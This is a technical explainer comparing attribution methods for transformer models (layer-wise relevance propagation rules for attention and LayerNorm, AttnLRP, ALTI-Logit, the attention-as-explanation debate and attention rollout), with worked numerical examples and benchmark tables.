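Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two trained models. One classified the sentiment of movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The other, a transformer for graphs called Graphormer, recognised handwritten MNIST digits from small image patches joined into a graph. For each example, they plotted the model's output against the sum of the explanation scores. With the repair, the points lay much closer to the line where the two are equal. With plain gradient × input, the sums on MNIST were almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues found this surprising and did not trace the cause, although the arithmetic of residual connections can give a sum the wrong sign.

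Small deviations remained after the repair, which they attributed to biases. Activation functions may also have contributed. Arras and colleagues report that this early implementation had no LRP rule for the activation function in the feedforward layers. BERT uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which turns an input of 1 into an output of 0.841. Gradient × input gives that output a relevance of 0.841 times the model's derivative with respect to it, but gives the input 1.083 times the same derivative, so the relevance grows by more than a quarter. In vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that the constant-weight rule for attention retained 82% of the relevance.

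Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation good. Dividing the output equally among all the tokens would also pass this test.

### Perturbation experiments

Ali and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores ranked the tokens well. In one test, they started from a text of only "unknown" symbols and restored the real tokens, most relevant first. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, which gives a larger area under the curve. For graphs, they added nodes to an empty graph instead. The table gives this area for plain gradient × input and for the repair, applied to either component alone or to both.

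| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention only | LayerNorm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB (reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| MELD (dialogue) | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
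| SEMAINE (dialogue) | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement comes from repairing LayerNorm. On every dataset, repairing LayerNorm alone gives at least three quarters of the gain from repairing both LayerNorm and attention. Repairing attention alone makes the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. This fits the algebra, since LayerNorm removes nearly all the relevance and attention only distorts it.

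In the other test, they removed tokens or nodes, starting with the least relevant, and measured how far the logits moved. The full repair reduced this error from 2.10 to 1.56 on SST-2 and from 0.87 to 0.65 on IMDB. On BACE, plain gradient × input had an error of 2.06, worse than the 1.95 for a random order, and the repair reduced it to 1.61. The full repair did best on all nine datasets in both tests, ahead of several methods based on attention weights, including attention rollout.

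These results are from 2022 and concern small models. The text classifiers were 81.3% accurate on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, and the Graphormers had two layers. The tests also used texts full of unknown symbols, which the model may handle differently from ordinary sentences.

Ali and colleagues also used the repaired method to look for bias in a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify SST-2 reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs and collected the scores of names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed most strongly towards a positive verdict, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the strongest towards a negative one. They did not swap names in otherwise identical sentences to check whether the scores predicted a real change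 in the verdict.

### A transformer as a linear function of one input

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, reached the same rule by a different route. They also fixed the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor, and they used ReLU as the activation function. For a given input, each ReLU unit amounts to multiplication by 1 or 0. Every remaining step is then linear, so any vector $h$ inside the network has the form

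$$h = \sum_i W_i x_i + \sum_l V_l b_l$$

where the $x_i$ are the token embeddings and the $b_l$ are the network's biases. The matrices $W_i$ and $V_l$ hold only for this input. For a logit, the term $W_i x_i$ equals gradient × input with the weights and divisors detached. Ohio State University's *Clippers 2/7* describes a similar decomposition by Byung-Doh Oh for models that generate text, which is also exact if the activation function consists of straight pieces.

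This form separates the contribution of the biases from that of the tokens. Yang and colleagues interpret the bias term as the model's prediction without any input, such as a language model's tendency to start a sentence with "The". But the tokens also influence this term, because they help determine which ReLU units are active. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a version that moves part of the bias term to the tokens.

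Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU unit and the bias contributes −1, so the output is 2. The basic decomposition records contributions of 2, 1 and −1. Without the tokens, the unit would receive −1 and output 0, so the revised version sets the bias's contribution to 0. It then splits the −1 between the tokens in proportion to their contributions, which leaves them with 1.333 and 0.667. These proportions become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so Yang and colleagues split the −1 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values instead.

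They tested both versions on an English-to-German translation model and a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the model's original prediction fell after they deleted the highest-scoring tokens (20% of the tokens for sentiment and four tokens for translation).

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
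| LIME | 37.39 | 19.09 | 68.66 |
| Deleting one token at a time | 53.29 | 59.67 | 68.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.60 | 30.56 | 68.23 |
| Integrated gradients, constant weights and divisors | 45.58 | 46.08 | 67.92 |
| Basic decomposition | 48.94 | 81.63 | 66.98 |
| Decomposition with bias moved to tokens | 57.69 | 87.11 | 67.95 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. By design, its scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and it accounts for changes in the attention weights. It still did worse than the basic decomposition on both sentiment datasets, where holding the weights and divisors constant improved it. On translation, holding them constant made it slightly worse, and all the methods in the table were within two points of each other.

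A decomposition can reveal effects that deleting one token at a time misses. For example, the model classified the review "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" as negative, although it is praise. The decomposition gave high scores to both occurrences of "failure". Single-token deletion did not reveal the effect of the first occurrence, because the prediction changes only when both are hidden.

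Yang and colleagues also compared the gradient that reaches the input through attention weights and divisors, which their assumption ignores, with the gradient that reaches it through everything else. The sizes were 0.000573 and 10.35 on SST-2, and 2.26 and 15.05 on translation, which suggests the assumption is safer for sentiment than for translation. However, the comparison leaves out mixed routes, which go through the attention weights in one layer and the values in another, so it probably understates the influence of the weights.

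Their method also required a change to the model. They replaced RoBERTa's GELU activation function with ReLU and trained the model further. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.1%, then recovered to 95.0% after additional training on general text. The explanations therefore describe the modified model, and explaining an existing GELU model would require another way to handle GELU.

### What constant weights leave out

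The constant-weight rule gives the query no relevance. In the two-token example, changing the query from 1 to −1 would swap the attention weights and lower the output from 1.731 to 1.269, yet the query's score is zero. In a sentence, a pronoun's query might make a head attend to the noun that the pronoun refers to. The noun gets credit for the information it supplies. The pronoun can still get credit through its own value and the residual stream, but it gets none for directing the head to the noun.

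*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that keys get no relevance either. A token whose value is zero therefore gets no relevance from the head, even if its key takes half the attention away from the other tokens.

The omission can also give a token's score the wrong sign for predicting the effect of deleting that token. The smaller token in the example has a score of 0.269, which suggests that it raises the output. But deleting it would give the other token all the weight and raise the output from 1.731 to 2. You et al. compared the rule's scores with the effect of masking each token of a text in BERT. The average correlation was 0.52 on SST and 0.26 on IMDB, so the scores only partly predicted the effect of masking. Achtibat et al. argue that stopping relevance at the softmax sidesteps the problem of explaining attention, and their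 method instead passes relevance on to the queries and keys.

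## Should relevance flow through the attention weights?

Researchers were already passing relevance through the softmax before Ali and colleagues chose to stop it there. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues adapted LRP to a translation model to measure how much each attention head mattered. Their backward pass ended at the layer under study, so it scored heads but not words. In 2021 they carried relevance further, using a Taylor expansion of the softmax. This expansion replaces the function near some point with a straight-line approximation, and the difference between the two is the remainder. They divided the remainder's relevance equally among the softmax's inputs.

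Achtibat and colleagues show that this division can make relevance explode. A token with an attention score of zero still has a positive attention weight, so its score can receive relevance. Passing that relevance back to the query and key then requires dividing by the score, which is zero. Other early methods have the same problem, although they pass the relevance of each attention weight straight to its score. In one example with LLaMA 2, both treatments produced relevance values as large as $10^{15}$, while the constant-weight rule and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. The comparison used AttnLRP's rules in all other layers, so it tests only the softmax treatments, not the complete earlier methods.

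### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP also starts from Taylor expansions. Suppose a component turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$. Near a chosen reference point,

$$y_j = \sum_i J_{ji} x_i + b_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point and $b_j$ is a constant that makes up the difference, including the approximation error. Input $i$ then receives the share $J_{ji} x_i / y_j$ of the relevance $R(y_j)$, and the constant receives $b_j / y_j$. To get a usable rule, one must choose the reference point and decide what to do with the constant's share.

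For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual scores. Raising score $s_i$ changes its own attention weight $a_i$ at the rate $a_i(1 - a_i)$ and every other weight $a_j$ at the rate $-a_j a_i$. Putting these derivatives into the formula and adding over all the weights gives

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j) \Big)$$

The rule does not redistribute the constant term's share of the relevance to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $n$ scores outputs $1/n$ for each score even when all are zero, as if it had a built-in bias. Arras and colleagues point out that the rule is gradient × input for this layer.

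Products need a different treatment, because a product is zero when its factors are zero. For $y = x_1 x_2$, gradient × input adds up to $2y$, as shown earlier, so the constant is $-y$. Dividing the constant equally leaves each factor with $y/2$, and each therefore receives half the relevance. An attention head's output is a sum of products of weights and values, so AttnLRP first splits the relevance in proportion to the products and then halves each part:

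$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\, o_{ip}} R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\, o_{ip}} R(o_{ip})$$

Here $p$ runs over the coordinates of the value vectors. The same rule divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

For normalisation, AttnLRP passes relevance straight through the division, which amounts to treating the divisor as fixed, as Ali and colleagues did. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule by expanding at a vector of zeros, where each output depends only on its own input. They then credit the expansion's constant term to that input too, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. The rule follows from this choice, and the linear approximation contributes little. With a variance of 1 and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, the linear term overestimates the output a thousandfold, and the constant term cancels the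 excess.

### The two-token head again

The head with a fixed query of 1 and the tokens 2 and 1 outputs 1.731, the sum of the products 1.462 and 0.269. AttnLRP splits each product equally between the value and the attention weight, so each receives 0.731 for the larger token and 0.134 for the smaller one. The softmax rule then assigns 0.197 of the weights' relevance to the larger token's score, −0.098 to the smaller token's score, and the other 0.767 to the softmax's constant. Each score is the product of the query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance equally between them.

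| Recipient | Gradient × input | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 2 | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0.731 |
| Value of token 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.134 |
| Key of token 2 | 0.393 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Key of token 1 | −0.197 | 0 | −0.049 |
| Query | 0.197 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Softmax constant | – | – | 0.767 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 2.124 | 1.731 | 1.731 |

Each product on the way to the output halves AttnLRP's scores relative to those of gradient × input. The scores are therefore half as large for the values, which pass through one product, and a quarter as large for the keys and the query, which pass through two. Arras and colleagues prove that a modified gradient × input reproduces AttnLRP in a whole transformer, and offer it as a simpler and faster implementation.

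The halving compounds with depth. Information that reaches the output through the values of three successive heads keeps an eighth of the relevance that the constant-weight rule would give it, while information that stays on the residual stream keeps all of it. AttnLRP therefore favours tokens whose information passed through fewer attention heads.

Only 0.964 of the output's 1.731 reaches the tokens and the query, so an explanation that lists only their scores omits 44% of the output. Achtibat and colleagues count the share assigned to the constant term as preserved, as they do for ordinary biases. But the constant is defined as whatever makes the equation balance, so by this accounting every Taylor expansion conserves relevance. Even plain gradient × input would conserve relevance in this example, with a constant of −0.393. A claim that AttnLRP conserves relevance therefore doesn't imply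 that its token scores add up to the logit.

Most of the constant's 0.767 can be attributed to the head's default behaviour. With both scores at zero, the head would give each token a weight of 0.5, and a constant that represented only this equal attention would receive 0.75. But the head would then output 1.5, all of it from the tokens' values, so the 0.75 could equally be credited to the tokens.

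The softmax rule gives queries and keys the least credit when a head attends almost entirely to one token. If the two tokens are 6 and 1, the larger one gets 99.3% of the attention and the output is 5.967. Equal attention would lower the output by 41%, compared with 13% in the original example, so the scores now matter more. But their share of the relevance falls from 5.7% to 1.4%, because a softmax close to its limit barely responds to small changes in the scores. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this saturation and point out that half the relevance inside attention still reaches the values, but that doesn't give the queries and keys any more credit.

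### Results on larger models

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens or image patches with a baseline value, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. Their faithfulness score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better. They tested a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, on 3,200 ImageNet images and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on 4,000 samples each from IMDB and Wikipedia. LLaMA 2 classified the IMDB reviews through an added output layer and predicted the next word on Wikipedia.

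Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL answered questions from SQuAD v2, where the answer is a passage in the text. For these models, the table gives the share of questions on which the highest-scoring token was in the answer, followed in brackets by a measure of how well the positively scored tokens overlapped with the answer. AtMan is a perturbation method that suppresses the attention to one token at a time. Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies attention weights by their gradients, then combines them across layers.

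| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
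| Constant weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Constant weights, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score on all three perturbation tests, and its lead over constant weights on LLaMA 2 was far larger than the standard errors. The SQuAD results were closer. AtMan's attributions overlapped more with the answers on Mixtral, and gradient-weighted rollout found the answer as often as AttnLRP did on Flan-T5. SQuAD also measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model used only the words of the answer. Achtibat and colleagues accept that this assumption isn't entirely accurate.

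These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sending relevance through attention weights. In the vision transformer, most of the improvement comes from the γ rule, which AttnLRP applies to linear layers. This rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. Adding it to the constant-weight method raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's other changes added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when efficiency matters.

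On Mixtral, AttnLRP's top token fell in the answer 46 percentage points more often than when the attention weights were treated as constants. On Flan-T5, the gain was 3 points. Achtibat and colleagues link this difference to Mixtral's expert layers, which contain another softmax, and to feedforward layers that multiply one activation by another. Much of the gain on Mixtral may therefore come from outside attention.

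Like other backward methods, AttnLRP handles long texts efficiently. With checkpointing, which recomputes some activations to save memory, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass whatever the length of the text, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. A perturbation method that changes one token at a time needs no extra memory for intermediate results, but it needs a forward pass for each token, which means 512 passes for the Wikipedia extracts and over 4,000 for the longest SQuAD text. KernelSHAP, a perturbation method that takes more compute, scored 4.71 on the vision transformer. Achtibat and colleagues did not run it on the language models because of the compute required.

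### The order of multiplication

You et al. criticize AttnLRP's product rule for violating implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If a network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Achtibat et al. also state the rule for several factors at once, and that version would give each input 8.

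You et al. tested this on small attention networks without a softmax, where the order of the matrix multiplications doesn't affect the output. They built two networks with identical weights but different multiplication orders, both 85% accurate on reduced MNIST images. The AttnLRP scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters for them. Without a softmax, the constant-weight rule also depends on the order, because a network that multiplies keys by values first never computes attention weights to hold constant.

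Their results on BERT are more directly relevant to ordinary attention. The table compares the constant-weight rule's correlations with masking, mentioned earlier, to those of other methods. It also shows the gap between the perturbation curves; a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with masking, SST | Correlation with masking, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
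| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Masking one token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, the constant-weight rule predicts the effect of masking a single token much better than AttnLRP does. When You and colleagues switched AttnLRP to constant weights in one layer at a time, agreement with the masking results improved most around layers 6 and 10 of BERT's 12. They suspect the softmax approximation causes the gap. When the scores are large but similar, attention looks evenly spread and the derivative gives little information about the effect of removing a token.

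On IMDB the two rules are nearly equal on this measure. The last row shows that low agreement with masking isn't necessarily a fault. When You et al. ranked the tokens of IMDB reviews by the masking effects themselves, the gap was less than half of AttnLRP's. In a long review, several words can support the same verdict, so masking any one of them changes little. In BERT, neither rule has consistently better perturbation curves, and AttnLRP's clear lead on LLaMA 2 does not appear.

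### Relevance carried by position

*Revisiting LRP* raises a different objection that applies to both rules, arguing that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance carried by position. Suppose a word's embedding contributes 3 to a coordinate, its position vector contributes 1, and the sum has a relevance of 8. An explanation that lists only the words then shows 6 and omits the 2 that belong to position.

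Many newer models, including LLaMA, instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In these models, position affects the output only through the attention scores and the mask. The constant-weight rule sends no relevance to the scores, so it cannot assign any relevance to position. AttnLRP sends relevance to the rotated queries and keys, but it treats the rotation as a fixed linear step and passes all of that relevance on to the tokens. Assigning relevance to position separately requires an additional rule.

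### Comparing methods on grammar

Arras and colleagues noticed that each of the leading decomposition methods had ranked first in its own developers' evaluation, and that some of them had never been compared in the same test. One of these methods was ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the residual stream to split the logit into one term per component, then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. It does not trace the feedforward contributions back to the tokens, so if they account for 4 of a logit of 10, the token scores add up to only 6. AttnLRP's softmax constant likewise leaves part of the prediction unassigned to any token.

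Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with two gradient methods, AttnLRP and the constant-weight version of LRP on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. They extended ALTI-Logit to LLaMA but left it out for BERT, whose post-norm design would have required major changes. The task was subject-verb agreement in real sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". They explained the difference between the two logits and measured, among other things, how much of the positive relevance fell on the subject.

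Explaining the difference between the two verb forms removes anything that makes both more likely, and the test does not require altered sentences, which a model may handle in unusual ways. But the test assumes that the model gets the verb's number from the subject. In "These keys", the word "these" carries the same information. If a model relied on "these", the test would penalize a faithful explanation.

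### Steering a model with relevance

Relevance scores can also help change a model's output. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. Allouche and Keshet found that text received most of the relevance and that the imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong.

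Allouche and Keshet's method, LIME, makes small changes to the keys and values each time the model generates a token. These changes raise the relevance of image or audio tokens while keeping the predicted probabilities close to the original ones, and they are discarded before the next token. The model's weights stay the same. This LIME is unrelated to the surrogate method of the same name.

On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.83% to 87.89%, compared with 87% for the best competing method. In a captioning test, the share of LLaVA's outputs that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of outputs that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and the share of real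 objects mentioned rose slightly.

These results suggest that AttnLRP partly captures how much a model relies on an image. They are weaker evidence for its treatment of attention, because the benchmarks compare complete methods. Relevance computed with the attention weights held constant might steer the model just as well.

### Does any principle settle the question?

Achtibat and colleagues derive all their rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which doesn't specify the reference point or how to treat the constant. AttnLRP expands the softmax at its actual scores and leaves the constant's share of the relevance with the constant, but it expands normalisation at zero and gives that share to the input. Expanding the softmax at zero as well would give the two scores in the example relevances of 0.25 and −0.125, instead of 0.197 and −0.098.

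Achtibat and colleagues also support the equal split of products with Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order of adding the factors. This argument assumes that an absent factor is zero. But attention weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, and equal attention is arguably a more natural baseline. With baseline weights of 0.5 and baseline values of zero, the Shapley values in the two-token example are 1.231 and 0.384 for the values and 0.231 and −0.116 for the weights. They add up to 1.731, with no constant left over. Shapley values therefore assign the larger token's value either 0.731 or 1.231, depending on the baseline.

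Satisfying implementation invariance doesn't show that a method is good either. Integrated gradients satisfies it, but its scores had almost no correlation with the effect of masking tokens in BERT. Conservation rules out plain gradient × input only if one leaves the constant term out of the total, and that stricter test also rules out AttnLRP's softmax rule.

The choice of rule for attention therefore rests on tests. AttnLRP ranks tokens better in LLaMA 2, while holding the attention weights constant better predicts the effect of masking a single word in short reviews with BERT. The methods agree more about normalisation, since AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and the method of Ali and colleagues all hold the divisor constant. The choice of attention rule also depends on the purpose of the explanation, because only a rule that sends relevance to the queries and keys can help explain why a head attended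 to one token rather than another.

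## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights can be used to explain a prediction without extra computation, because the network already produces them. For example, to see why BERT classed a review as negative, one could look up how much weight the classification marker at the start of the input gives to each word. But as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, this considers only a head's queries and keys and ignores the rest of the network.

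### What the weights leave out

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a value near zero adds almost nothing to the output:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.500 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.509 |

Token A has 90% of the attention but supplies less than 2% of the output. Its weight still matters, because without A all the attention would go to B and the output would rise to 5. A large weight can therefore mean that a token supplies information, or only that it draws attention away from other tokens.

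The weights also don't measure the contribution of the residual stream or the feedforward layer. If the stream already holds 20 in this coordinate, the head changes it only to 20.509.

Attention weights also don't depend on which output one wants to explain. A classifier computes the scores for "positive" and "negative" in the same run, with the same attention weights. In a review that praises the cast and mocks the script, both the praise and the mockery may have large weights, but the weights don't show which words support which class.

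### The evidence against

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. The network gives each word a hidden vector, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer makes a prediction from the average. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

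They first compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one word is removed. They computed the gradients with the attention weights held constant, so the gradient score is the absolute value of gradient × input under the constant-weight rule. The table gives the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For datasets with two classes, the figures are for the first class.

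| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (reviews) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions on news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two facts (questions) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column shows results for a simpler encoder that replaces the BiLSTM and processes each word separately. With this encoder, attention agrees much better with the gradient. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden vectors cause the weaker agreement, since each can contain information from every word in the text.

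A modest correlation is weak evidence against attention, because other attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.57. The result on SST is therefore unremarkable, but 0.08 on the newsgroup posts is still low. Jain and Wallace also found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention on every dataset except SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

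In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the largest weight fell on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction of 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random 100 times, the median change in the output was 0.006. They also searched each text for the weights that differed most from the original ones without changing the prediction by more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the difference was close to the largest possible. Hospital notes that the network classed as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words determine the prediction there, and moving attention away from them changed it.

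When the encoder mixes information across words, attention weights can change with little effect on the prediction. If the hidden vectors of three words are simplified to the numbers 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. Most of the attention has moved from the first word to the third, but the average barely changes because the hidden vectors of those two words contain nearly the same information.

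Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the output layer again. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged for 86% to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing that sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, but often only slightly more, even when their weights differed by 0.4.

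Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight did better. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the texts. The gradient has some advantage in this test because they computed it from the probability of the decision they were trying to change. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits the result of Jain and Wallace.

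### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text, whereas the search chose weights freely and separately for each text. It shows that the output layer can give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained network would produce them. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the network's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

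A stricter test trains a second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes this test, which produces networks with different weights on classification datasets. An attempt to extend it to question answering and pairs of sentences failed to produce different weights. This could mean that these tasks require particular attention weights, or only that the training procedure didn't suit them. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) also reports that attention weights were essential to explaining models that compare two texts. A network that has to find the sentence that answers a question predicts less well if it attends to the wrong sentence, whereas a film review usually contains several words that support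 the same verdict.

Neither side showed that attention weights are faithful, though the reply weakens the claim that they cannot be. Whether they are faithful seems to depend on the task and on how much the encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer.

### What carries over to transformers

These experiments used networks with one or two attention layers on top of a simpler encoder. Jain and Wallace also tried the scaled dot-product scores that transformers use and got similar results, but Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention.

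The explanation in terms of mixing also applies to transformers, probably more strongly. A weight on a position is a weight on a single token only in the first layer. In BERT's twelfth layer, a large weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that eleven blocks have modified.

A transformer head can also give exactly the same output for different weights. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so in a text with many more tokens than that, some changes to the weights always leave the head's output unchanged. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) cites this result as a reason for caution. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the network's queries and keys might never produce the alternative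 weights.

A transformer also has many sets of attention weights. BERT has 144 heads, each with a weight for every pair of positions, so any explanation based on attention needs a rule for combining these weights.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, from 2020, traces attention through all the layers. It averages the weights over the heads of layer $\ell$ to get a matrix $\bar{A}_\ell$, in which row $i$ contains the weights that position $i$ gives to the others. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the matrices from the last layer down to the first:

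$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + \bar{A}_\ell), \qquad C = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

Chefer and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which changes only the scale. For a classifier, the explanation is the row of $C$ that belongs to the classification marker.

With two tokens and two layers, suppose the average weights are

$$\bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

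Adding the identity and halving gives

$$\hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.63 & 0.37 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, 90% of the first position's attention goes to the second position. Rollout still attributes 63% of the result to the first token, because the residual stream keeps half of the first position's own vector and the second position already contains information from the first token.

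Rollout corrects for mixing between positions, but it still uses only the attention weights. It assumes that the head and the residual stream always contribute equally, so it would give the same credit to the 0.509 and the 20 in the earlier example. Its scores are the same for every class and cannot be negative, so a word that counts against the prediction can appear to support it. Chefer and colleagues found that rollout often highlighted irrelevant tokens.

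### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. For each head, they compute the relevance $R_\ell$ of every attention weight with a form of LRP, and the gradient $\nabla A_\ell$ of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. They multiply the two, keep only the positive results and average over the heads:

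$$\hat{A}_\ell = I + \text{mean}_h \left( \nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell \right)^+$$

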